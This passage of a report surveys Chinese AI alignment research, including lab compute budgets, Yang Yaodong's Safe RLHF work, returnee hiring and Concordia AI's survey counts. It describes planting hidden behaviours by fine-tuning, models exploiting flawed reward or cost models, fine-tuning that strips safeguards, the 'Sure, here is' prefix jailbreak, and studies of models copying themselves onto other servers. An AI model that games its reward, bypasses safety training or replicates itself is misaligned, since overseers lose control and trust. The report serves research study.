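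The lab pays for people and computing from the same funds. A second postdoc would cost 1.05 million yuan over three years, almost the entire computing budget in the middle case. That makes a reserved share of a university's own GPUs very valuable, possibly more so than a better matching rate. Further grants and the computing vouchers that some cities issue can also help. *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that NSFC expected to fund about 12,000 more projects for young scientists this year.

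### Which alignment experiments fit

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model reads. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Older chips and many Chinese ones would take longer.

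Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. For an open model with 7 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new text, the calculation is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about three hours on one GPU, which would cost 60 yuan. A researcher could use such a run to plant a hidden bad habit in a model and then test whether safety training removes it. With 70 billion parameters and a billion tokens, the run takes about 290 GPU hours and costs 5,800 yuan. A serious study needs comparisons and repeats. Ten versions of that larger experiment, with five runs each, would take about 14,500 hours, roughly a quarter of the middle budget.

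A startup package can also support interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so recording the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model over a billion tokens would take about ten GPU hours. Training tools to analyse the recordings takes more computation, and storing them can be inconvenient, but a group could do this many times.

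Reinforcement learning is harder to afford because the model has to generate huge numbers of answers, which are then rewarded if they are good. Alignment researchers care about it because a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward. An experiment that occupied 64 GPUs for a week would use about 10,750 GPU-hours, so the middle budget would pay for five, including any that failed. The largest open models are hard to run even without training them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, doesn't fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

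The group could not train a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that leading companies had passed by 2025, would take about 69 million GPU hours and cost almost 1.4 billion yuan. The group's 60,000 hours would cover less than a thousandth of the run. It could study frontier models through whatever paid access it could get, but if a dangerous behaviour appeared only in the strongest closed models, the group could not examine their internals to find out why.

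### Compared with an American package or a company salary

American universities seldom publish what they offer individual professors, so this comparison assumes an American package of $590,000, the same as the middle case. An American professor often has to cover a doctoral student's stipend, benefits and tuition from grants or startup money. At an assumed $90,000 a year, the nine student-years in the Chinese budget would cost $810,000, more than the whole package. In the Chinese example, they cost the lab about $66,000 because the university pays most of the expense.

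Renting GPUs costs about the same for Chinese and American labs. The Chinese package therefore has its largest advantage in research that needs many students, and little or none in research that mainly needs chips. Some American departments guarantee students' funding for a year or two, which narrows the gap. An American professor who wins a large grant can usually use it to admit more students, but a Chinese professor with the money may still lack places for them.

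Companies compete with universities on pay. Shenzhen's human resources bureau lists 44 scarce jobs in the AI industry, including head of an AI research institute, which pays at least 1.5 million yuan a year. Over six years that is at least 9 million yuan. Anhui would pay 8 million, including a settling-in allowance that makes the gap smaller than the difference in salaries. Nanchang would pay 4 to 6.6 million if the professor took the housing subsidy. But the Shenzhen job requires at least eight years' experience in a similar post, so few early-career researchers would qualify. Someone leaving a leading American AI company would usually take a much larger pay cut.

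But a professor can choose a research topic that no company would fund, and few people with a strong interest in alignment would take a university job for the salary.

### How packages disappoint

A startup offer may depend on a government budget set later. Shenzhen University's financial technology institute tells candidates for its "Hundred Talents" posts that startup funds and some allowances will depend on how much the city actually issues, so the professor bears the loss if Shenzhen pays less than expected. Anhui starts paying its salary and settling-in allowance only after the professor has won the national award and arrived full-time, and it gives no timetable for the allowance or the matching funds.

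Late payment can hurt a laboratory even when the money eventually comes. In the middle budget, staff cost 800,000 yuan a year. If the university's match of 2 million yuan came a year late, the national award could cover salaries in the meantime, but a careful professor would put off renting GPUs until it came. The group would lose much of a year's experiments while the professor's tenure clock kept running.

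Unfilled student places deprive the group of labour that money can't easily replace. If the group got one new student a year, it would have six student-years of work over the three years instead of nine. It would save 150,000 yuan, enough for 7,500 GPU hours.

Spending rules limit what a professor can do with a grant. Shanghai requires Pujiang winners to submit a budget and spend the money only on the approved work. If a winner changes jobs or goes abroad and can't finish, the employer has to return the unspent money. A professor who proposed research on robot vision and then became interested in deceptive language models might have to wait for the next grant to study them. The overseas fund, however, lets winners choose their research direction.

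The tenure review puts the whole package at risk. Anhui describes its post as both tenure-track and on the state payroll, so a payroll place may not protect a professor from the review. Neither Anhui nor SRIAS states in its advertisement what a professor must publish to pass. This matters especially to alignment researchers, because reviewers may not count the conferences and workshops where much of the field's work appears. Shenzhen University's institute pays its position allowance for a six-year support period, so a professor's income there may fall at about the time they get a permanent job.

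A professor who is dismissed for failing loses the salary, has to find new supervisors for students who are halfway through their doctorates, and has to leave behind equipment that belongs to the university. If the family lives in a leased campus flat like Guangxi's, they will probably have to move too.

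## Returnees hired before 2023 and how they came to alignment

Before 2023, few computer scientists anywhere worked on aligning language models, so a Chinese university that recruited an AI professor from abroad was usually hiring for expertise in something else. One well-documented example is Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who trained in London in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. He now runs an alignment group, and its best-known method, Safe RLHF, applies a technique to chatbots that he had earlier used on simulated robots.

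### From London to Peking University

Yang earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London (UCL), according to his Peking University staff page, *Yaodong Yang*. His thesis covered reinforcement learning with very large numbers of agents. Each agent's best action depends on what all the others do, so the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as agents are added. One of his solutions let each agent respond to the average behaviour of its neighbours. He applied his methods to self-driving cars and to population changes in nature, but none of the thesis's main contributions concerned safety.

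He then held several jobs that a Chinese recruiter would have had to compete with. He was a senior manager for machine learning at the insurer American International Group, according to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang* adds that he was a principal researcher at Huawei's British operation. The British government had also selected him under its own scheme for exceptional talent. Just before returning, he was an assistant professor at King's College London, so he already had a faculty post, unlike most of the postdocs who accepted Young Thousand Talents awards.

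The university's page doesn't give the year he returned, so the best clues are the affiliations on his papers. Peking University made him a Boya assistant professor, which is the university's own title. His biographies list prizes and former employers but no Chinese national talent award, salary or startup package, so we can't tell from his case what a particular grant bought.

The staff page lists his research areas as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems. It mentions a prize from 2022, so it was written or updated that year or later, but it doesn't mention alignment. By December 2023, the Singapore biography described him as leading the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab and working on "value alignment" for artificial general intelligence.

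### Robots with a cost limit

A program that only maximises reward may do dangerous things. A self-driving car rewarded for arriving early, for example, may learn to run red lights. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called a cost, whenever the program does something unsafe. The program must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit.

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended this idea to several agents at once, with Yang as the last and corresponding author. Their problem was to

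maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢⱼ(π) ≤ cᵢⱼ for every agent i and every cost j.

Here π is the agents' joint policy, the rule by which they choose actions. J is their expected total shared reward, Jᵢⱼ is agent i's expected total cost of type j, and cᵢⱼ is the limit on that cost. Several agents make this harder because two cars that each drive safely on an empty road can still collide at a junction.

The paper presents two algorithms. One solves the constrained problem in small steps, with a proof that no step reduces the expected reward or breaks a cost limit. The other, MAPPO-Lagrangian, replaces the hard limit with an adjustable penalty on cost. In tests on simulated robots, both stayed within the limits and earned rewards comparable to those of other methods.

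This work may have begun before Yang left London. The paper first appeared in October 2021, and its two lead authors were in Munich and Oxford, with others at UCL and two Shanghai universities. It gives Yang's address as Peking University and BIGAI, a Beijing institute for general AI, but authors can change an address when they revise a preprint, so the first draft could have come before or after his move. He continued with the subject in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field that gives the same address for him.

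This work differed from alignment research on chatbots in how unsafe behavior was defined. Whoever builds a robot simulator decides what counts as unsafe and writes it into the code, and the algorithm is trained to stay within those limits. Nobody can write down a formula for a harmful chatbot answer, so researchers first have to find out what people consider harmful. Yang evidently knew some of the AI safety literature, since the 2021 paper cites a 2016 article on the subject by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues.

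### Two sets of labels

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023, a Peking University team had released a safer chatbot called Beaver. EEPW's *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (2023) describes it as part of China's first reproducible benchmark for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers the reward model scores highly.

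A single ranking makes annotators judge helpfulness and harm at once. Suppose a user has stolen a necklace and asks how to keep the police from finding out. Detailed instructions would be more helpful, but a refusal would be less harmful. Each annotator has to decide privately how to weigh the two, and they may decide differently.

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper dates from July 2023 and appears to be the group's first on language-model safety. The researchers took provocative questions, mostly from a dataset published by Anthropic, and had Alpaca, a small Stanford chatbot, answer them. A team of more than 70 annotators checked each question and answer together against 14 kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and controversial political topics. A pair counted as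 safe only if it posed none of these risks. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels covering 99,734 distinct pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Annotators gave the same safety label about 82% of the time but agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness rankings and 61% of the harmlessness rankings. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the rankings are a noisy guide to what people want.

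Collecting data on this scale also costs money, which the laboratory budget in the last section didn't include. The group reported in its next paper that annotators earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. If each safety label took a minute, the labels would have taken about 5,600 hours and cost roughly $45,000 in wages, not counting the rankings. That is as much as an entire Pujiang grant from Shanghai.

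### How Safe RLHF works

In *Safe RLHF* (October 2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues applied constrained reinforcement learning to the two sets of labels. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harm judgements. Each model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number.

The reward model learns from comparisons alone. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training minimises

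−log σ(R(y₁, x) − R(y₂, x)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

A safety limit needs an absolute scale, and the cost model has one because it also learns from the safe and unsafe labels. For each labelled answer, training adds the term

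−log σ(s · C(y, x)),

with s = +1 for a harmful answer and s = −1 for a harmless one. This pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them. The rankings then order the answers on each side by how bad they are.

Ideally the chatbot would earn the highest possible reward while every answer it could ever give had a cost of zero or less. Training can't check every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average instead:

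maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0.

E is the average over prompts and over the chatbot's answers. The researchers choose d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. The problem has the same form as the one for robots, except that reward and cost come from people's judgements instead of a simulator.

| | Multi-agent control, 2021 | Safe RLHF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the program controls | Several agents, such as simulated robots | One chatbot's answers |
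| Source of the reward | The simulator | A model of which answers people find more helpful |
| Source of the cost | The simulator | A model of which answers people find harmful |
| Limit | Each agent's expected total cost | Average cost of an answer |
| How training enforces it | Constrained steps or an adjustable penalty | An adjustable penalty |

The adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, a standard device for solving problems with constraints. It turns the task into

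min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ),

where θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, J_R for its average reward and J_C for its average cost plus d. Training alternates between the two. It changes θ to make the expression smaller, which means more reward and less cost, and then changes λ to make it larger. If average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If cost is below the limit, λ falls and the chatbot can concentrate on being helpful.

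Suppose making an answer more detailed adds 2 points of reward and 3 points of cost. When λ is 0.5, the change is worth 2 − (0.5 × 3) = 0.5, so training encourages it. When λ has risen to 1, the change is worth 2 − (1 × 3) = −1, so training discourages it. Developers still have to choose the limit, but they don't have to guess in advance how much weight to give harm relative to help.

### What the experiments found

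Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca three times. After each of the first two rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On a set of test prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

The model also became more helpful, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. Human judges compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains mean judges would prefer its answer to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

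The fall from 53% to 2% is weaker evidence for the Lagrange multiplier than it seems. Alpaca was easy to improve because it answered so many dangerous questions, and part of the gain must have come from the new prompts and labels the researchers added along the way. A better test is their comparison of Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF that subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, for which they tried seven rates from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high rates improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate rates, 1 and 2, improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. However, GPT-4 judged this comparison, and the researchers tested only one small model.

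Annotators also agreed more often when they labeled helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

A limit on average cost still allows some very bad answers. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the chatbot passes with d set to zero. This may not matter much for rude remarks, but for instructions on making a weapon, the single worst answer matters most. The training also depends on the cost model, which misclassified about one in seven test answers in the last two rounds. A chatbot can therefore meet the limit partly by giving harmful answers that the cost model fails to recognise.

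Other researchers have since tried to replace the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two such methods. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee that the model is safe, and RAD puts a condition on the whole distribution of costs. The 2026 paper's own method doesn't change the model's parameters and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes its answer. Researchers outside China were still starting from Safe RLHF's objective nearly three years after it appeared.

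### Models that drift back

The group then asked how long the effects of this kind of training last. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further, and earlier studies had shown that a little more training can remove its safeguards, even when the new data are harmless. Dai and colleagues had warned in *Safe RLHF* that a bad actor could use their published data with the objectives reversed.

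*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation called elasticity. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text and then from a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. When someone trains it a little more on something else, it tends to return to what it learned first. The paper also describes a rebound, in which models with more alignment training revert faster once someone starts to reverse that training.

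Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts the next word well can also store the text in less space. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, so it gives priority to the larger dataset. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ.

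|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ measures how far the disturbance moves the model away from that dataset. The product is the same for both datasets, so if the original text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of further training moves the model about 1,000 times as far from its alignment data as from the original text.

The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learned all the datasets together, whereas real developers train on them one after another. Because these are strong simplifications, the factor of 1,000 is an order of magnitude at best. The experiments provide separate support. In models of several types and sizes, performance on the alignment task fell quickly under further training, then levelled off near the model's original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those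 that had learned from more text.

Ji and colleagues won a Best Paper award for this work at the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language research. The work also shows a limit of their earlier result, since a chatbot that gives harmful answers 2.45% of the time at release may not stay that safe if users can retrain it.

### The group's present work

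Yang's group has also tried to define the field for other Chinese researchers. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a survey in Chinese, meant to be suitable for beginners, with tutorials on an accompanying website. It sets out four goals for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also cites the warning by AI experts and public figures that AI could cause human extinction, so the group's stated concerns go well beyond offensive chatbots. The address given on the survey is Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance.

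More recent papers apply the approach to other kinds of systems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) adapts Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text. Yang's publication list, *Yaodong Yang*, includes SafeMCP, which predicts what an AI agent might do with a tool, withholds tools that would give the agent dangerous power, and intervenes if that fails. Its tests include a benchmark for power-seeking, which relates much more closely to the worry about losing control of AI than the stolen necklace does. Yang has also returned to game theory, with a paper on how language models could negotiate a consensus between cultures.

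He also has influence outside the university. His Berggruen Institute biography describes him as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and credits him with a leading role in aligning three models, including Baichuan2, from the Chinese company Baichuan. In Shanghai's Lin-gang free-trade zone, the Peking University International S&T Innovation Center's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* presents a project based on his team's dataset and algorithm.

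Alignment is still only part of his work. His team won a 2022 competition in dexterous manipulation, and AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough*, a page on a recruitment site, lists him as chief scientist of a joint laboratory between the university and the company PsiBot. *Yaodong Yang*, a page in a bibliographic database, lists at least 243 papers under his name from 2017 to 2025. That is too many for one person to write in nine years, so most of them must depend on students and collaborators.

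### What Yang brought with him

Judging by the dates, Yang took up alignment at Peking University. The chatbot work, by a team there, became public in May 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had grown into an alignment agenda with several papers and a stated program. He may have brought constrained reinforcement learning with him, since the October 2021 robot paper had lead authors in Europe, but the date of his move is uncertain.

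Even if he did bring it, there is no sign in his work from London of the group's new contribution in 2023, which was to learn the limits on a system's behaviour from human judgements. In that case, someone could still fairly say that he brought alignment too, because a robot that stays within its designers' limits is acting as they intend, and Safe RLHF uses nearly the same mathematics. But that definition would also count much of control engineering as alignment.

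Some of the expertise was already in China. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, September 2022) presented another method for keeping a program within cost limits. (The first author, Long Yang, is a different Yang.) Two of its authors, Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai, were then at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and later became lead authors of *Safe RLHF* at Peking University, where Dai used the first name Josef. If recruitment helped to create this group, it did so partly by bringing together a professor and students who already knew constrained reinforcement learning.

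The timing suggests that events outside the university mattered at least as much as the job. Alpaca came out in March 2023, which gave academics a cheap chatbot to experiment on, and the Peking team released Beaver about two months later. Yang could have downloaded Alpaca just as easily in London, but it is harder to say whether he could have assembled the same students and paid for 70 annotators there.

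Yang's change of subject was also probably less risky than most of those that Huang and colleagues studied. He kept his method and applied it to a new subject, so he could keep publishing with the skills that had got him hired. Other returnees can do the same if their existing techniques suit language models.

### Interpretability, robustness and human values

Several other established AI professors in China work in fields that lead naturally to alignment. Zhang Quanshi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies interpretability, and Ma Xingjun of Fudan University studies adversarial robustness. Zhu Songchun, who left Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020, is interested in how machines can model human values. Wu Yi of Tsinghua University works on reinforcement learning, as Yang does.

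Interpretability researchers first wanted to know why a network had labeled a picture a cat, for example. They might measure which parts of the picture, or which internal features, changed the answer most. Researchers can use much the same measurements on a language model to look for signs that it has the correct answer internally but gives the user a different one. The research becomes alignment work when its purpose is to find out whether a model is doing something its designers did not intend.

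In adversarial robustness, an attacker looks for the small change to an input that does the most damage, such as a pattern of dots that makes a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The defender then trains the model on the worst cases the attacker can find. Chatbots have a similar weakness, since a carefully worded prompt can get around their safety training. The old methods don't transfer perfectly, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word, and a successful prompt may look nothing like the original question. Much of this research is security in the narrow sense, because it protects a system against hostile users but does less to show whether the system behaves well when nobody is attacking it.

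Value modelling starts from what people do. If someone repeatedly takes a longer road to avoid a motorway, a program can infer that they care about something other than speed. The reward model in RLHF is a simple version, since it infers what people value from the answers they choose. A household robot would need a richer version, because it would have to keep revising its estimate while working with someone whose wishes it only partly understood.

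Reinforcement learning can lead researchers to alignment by a different route from Yang's. Programs trained only with copies of themselves often develop behaviors that a human partner can't follow. Training them to cooperate with unfamiliar people partly means teaching them to learn what those people are trying to do.

Whether each of these four professors brought alignment to China or adopted it there depends on when they began sustained alignment work, which can't be determined from their specialism alone. In these fields, that date can depend on how the work is labelled. A method for explaining image classifiers could have been called computer vision in 2018 and AI safety in 2024 with little change to the mathematics. Yang's case is easier to judge because his publications shift visibly from simulated robots to human judgements of chatbot answers.

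## Returnees hired since 2023 and their share of Chinese AI safety research

Unlike Yang Yaodong and other earlier returnees, professors who moved to China after 2023 could already be working on chatbot safety when they arrived. The closest examples are He Tianxing and Lyu Kaifeng, two young professors at Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS).

### Safety research begun abroad

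He Tianxing earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a postdoc at the University of Washington and joined Tsinghua around 2024. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, he and his supervisor James Glass wrote *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, which tested whether a message that a real user might type could make a dialogue program reply with abuse. They listed malicious sentences, then used a search algorithm that changed a message one word at a time to make the program more likely to produce one of those sentences. The search often succeeded. AI companies now routinely run this kind of test, which researchers call red-teaming.

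He Tianxing and Glass then trained dialogue programs on the bad examples to make such replies less likely. In 2023 he helped develop SemStamp, a watermark for identifying machine-written text. It favours sentences with certain meanings, so it survives paraphrasing better than the many watermarks that favour certain words.

Lyu Kaifeng studied at Tsinghua as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate at Princeton and held a research fellowship at Berkeley before returning around 2025. Most of his work is mathematical theory about how neural networks learn, but *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is about how chatbots lose their safeguards under further training, a problem Ji and colleagues were also studying. Developers often add a safety instruction before each user's message. Lyu and colleagues found that the chatbot kept more of its safeguards if developers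 left this instruction out during further training and restored it when people used the model.

Lyu also co-wrote *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A chatbot learns to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows from that. If an attacker can make the answer begin with "Sure, here is", the chatbot will often go on to give the harmful instructions. The paper proposed training chatbots on answers that begin with harmful content and then turn into a refusal.

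He Tianxing more plausibly brought a line of safety research to China than Lyu did, because his earlier papers span five years. Lyu's two papers came out within months of each other, and other people led one of them. It is unclear whether safety has become the main subject of either professor's group at Tsinghua. Tsinghua's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, gives AI safety three of its 32 pages on AI, compared with 13 each for large models and robots. It puts computer security in a separate section, so the institute at least treats AI safety as its own subject.

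The talent programs' role is also unclear. Neither man had the 36 months of work abroad that the national fund for young scientists normally requires, so both would have needed an exemption. Tsinghua could have hired them without a national award.

Ma Yi, who moved from the University of California, Berkeley, to the University of Hong Kong in 2023, is a more senior example, though Hong Kong's universities recruit under their own system. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, describes his attempt to build language models whose inner workings people can interpret mathematically. He began designing interpretable networks at Berkeley. The research could help alignment researchers see what a model is doing, but Ma's interest in it is broader than safety.

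Tsinghua has also hired safety researchers of the same generation who never left. Dong Yinpeng, at its College of AI, did his doctorate and postdoc at Tsinghua and has studied attacks on neural networks since about 2017. His case suggests that recruitment from abroad does not fully explain Tsinghua's new safety work.

### The Qingzhi AI safety hub

Tsinghua University announced on 21 July 2026 that it had launched the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) and held an international symposium on AI safety. The host was the College of AI, which the university set up in April 2024 under the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, according to the college. Yao is also dean of IIIS, where He Tianxing and Lyu work.

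Nathan Labenz attended the launch and described it on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Speakers repeatedly said they wanted the hub to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which both give safety researchers from different organisations a place to work together. They had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and wanted theirs to be among the best. The hub would host researchers from abroad for residencies in Beijing and pay for its own students to visit other hubs.

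Slides from the presentations carried the logos of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; METR, which measures how much models can do on their own; and Palisade Research, which has shown a model breaking into another server and copying itself there. The logos of Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute also appeared. The speakers evidently wanted to study loss of control as well as the security of ordinary software.

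The founding board had five members. One was a European professor who was taking a post at Tsinghua to help develop and lead the hub. This professor is moving to China for a job in AI safety but would not appear in any study of returnees unless he or she is of Chinese origin.

The organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz took this to mean philanthropy, but he named no donor or amount. If he is right, the hub is an exception to the usual shortage of private money for Chinese safety research. A foreign visitor's six months in Beijing may also be easier to fund through a private donor than through a talent program that expects winners to stay for three years.

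The exchanges could make research topics depend less on recruitment. A Tsinghua student who spends a summer at Constellation can return with a new research question without changing jobs, and a visitor from London can introduce one to their hosts. A count of faculty hires would not include either trip.

### Where the leaders of the main groups trained

Concordia AI's latest survey of the field, released on 14 July 2026, lists 28 key research groups. The 2024 edition is a better starting point for tracing careers because it is smaller and explains exactly how Concordia chose the groups.

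Concordia first collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Frontier AI here means large general-purpose models, plus narrower systems that could be dangerous, such as those for designing biological agents. For each paper, Concordia noted the last two or three authors, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if at least one of its members was among these authors on three or more of the papers.

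Eleven groups passed. The table below omits ByteDance's group because its safety researchers were based in the United States. Tianjin University's language group is probably one of the other ten.

Concordia's report does not list where the leaders trained. Most of the names, careers and dates here come from general knowledge of the field, and checking them against each leader's CV could change some of them. Several groups have more than one senior member, so the table lists one prominent leader for each.

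| Group | Leader | Doctorate | Long post abroad | Returned | Early paper on language-model safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, Conversational AI | Huang Minlie | China | None known | – | 2021 |
| Tsinghua, Natural Language Processing Lab | Liu Zhiyuan | China | None known | – | 2023 |
| Fudan, Natural Language Processing | Qiu Xipeng | China | None known | – | 2023 |
| Microsoft Research Asia, Societal AI | Xie Xing | China | None known | – | 2023 |
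| Shanghai Jiao Tong, AI Security Lab | Zhang Zhuosheng | China | None known | – | 2024 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong, Generative AI Research | Liu Pengfei | China | United States | About 2022 or 2023 | 2023 |
| Peking University, alignment group | Yang Yaodong | Britain | Britain | About 2021 | 2023 |
| Tianjin, Natural Language Processing | Xiong Deyi | China | Singapore | About 2013 | 2023 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Qiao Yu | Japan | Japan | About 2010 | 2023 |
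| Peking University, Computer Vision and Digital Art | Wang Yizhou | United States | United States | About 2008 | 2024 |

Five of these ten leaders are returnees. Leading Chinese universities recruit heavily from abroad in every science, so this share does not show that returnees are more likely than their colleagues to take up safety. The group is also so small that reclassifying one person would change the share by ten percentage points.

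The dates are more informative, and they suggest that returnees mostly did not bring their safety research with them. The five returnees came back between about 2008 and 2023, but the early safety papers, by returnees and everyone else, all date from 2021 to 2024. If returnees had mostly brought the research with them, those who returned earlier should have started it earlier. Wang returned about 15 years before Liu Pengfei, yet Wang's group seems to have started safety research slightly later than Liu's.

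Liu Pengfei is the only leader in the table who might count as hired since 2023. He did his doctorate at Fudan University and a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University before setting up his group in Shanghai. He also co-authored *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), written mostly by researchers at Meta. *LIMA* found that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could teach a large model to answer in the style of an assistant. It appeared in May 2023, close to his move, so it is hard to say whether he started working on alignment before he moved or in Shanghai. The paper also dealt more with making a model useful than with preventing harm.

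Only two of the ten leaders, Liu Pengfei and Wang, came from the United States. Wang returned about a decade before the China Initiative began in 2018, so American investigators could have directly influenced at most one leader's return, Liu's. Listing Zhou Bowen, the present director of Shanghai AI Lab, as its leader would not change this, because he left the United States before the initiative began. He spent many years at IBM there, then joined the Chinese company JD.com in 2017.

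This result does not apply to professors hired more recently. He Tianxing and Lyu both came from American universities after the investigations had begun, and neither could have been on the 2024 list as a Tsinghua group leader. Concordia's rule excludes most new professors, because few can recruit students, finish three projects and be last author on three papers within about a year of opening a laboratory. The 28 groups of 2026 may therefore include a larger share of recent returnees.

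### When the papers appeared

| Period | Papers a month | Yearly growth since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | – |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | About fivefold |
| June 2025 | About 36 | About 1.9-fold |
| April 2026 | 57 | About 1.7-fold |

The first two figures are averages from Concordia's 2024 edition. The other two come from its 2026 edition, as reported by EconoTimes. Each of those covers only one month, so a conference deadline could have raised either one. The growth rates are calculated between the midpoints of consecutive periods.

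Output grew fastest before May 2024, when He Tianxing was just moving to Tsinghua and Lyu was still in the United States. The professors with safety experience from abroad therefore came too late to have started the growth, although they could have added to it later.

As a rough estimate, if Chinese universities have hired ten returnees since 2023 who already worked on safety, and each of their groups now produces six papers a year that meet Concordia's rule, together they would publish five a month. That is about a quarter of the increase in monthly output since June 2025 and a tenth of the increase since 2023. At that rate, universities would need to have hired about 100 such returnees to account for all of the growth since 2023, more than three times the number of key groups Concordia found in China.

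The calculation leaves out what returnees teach their colleagues. Ash and colleagues found that recruits raised the output of existing scholars in their departments. A professor from Princeton might do the same for a colleague who has never thought about alignment, although that colleague could also learn from the Princeton papers.

### Leaders who trained in China

Several established groups started publishing on safety without first hiring anyone from abroad, as we would expect if Chinese-trained researchers produced most of the growth. Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua released a collection of unsafe chatbot replies in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Concordia later merged its separate listings for two groups because, by 2024, Huang led the relevant work of both.

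Zeng Yi, also trained in China, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment and is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Superalignment usually means aligning systems more capable than people. The Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. In February 2026, the Beijing institute published tests of more than 20 leading models. The tests covered catastrophic risks and agents that take risky actions on their own.

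One of the best-known Chinese papers on loss of control also came from a team led by a researcher trained in China, Yang Min, who took his doctorate at Fudan. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), his team at Fudan gave tools to two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The result shows that the models could copy themselves when told to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

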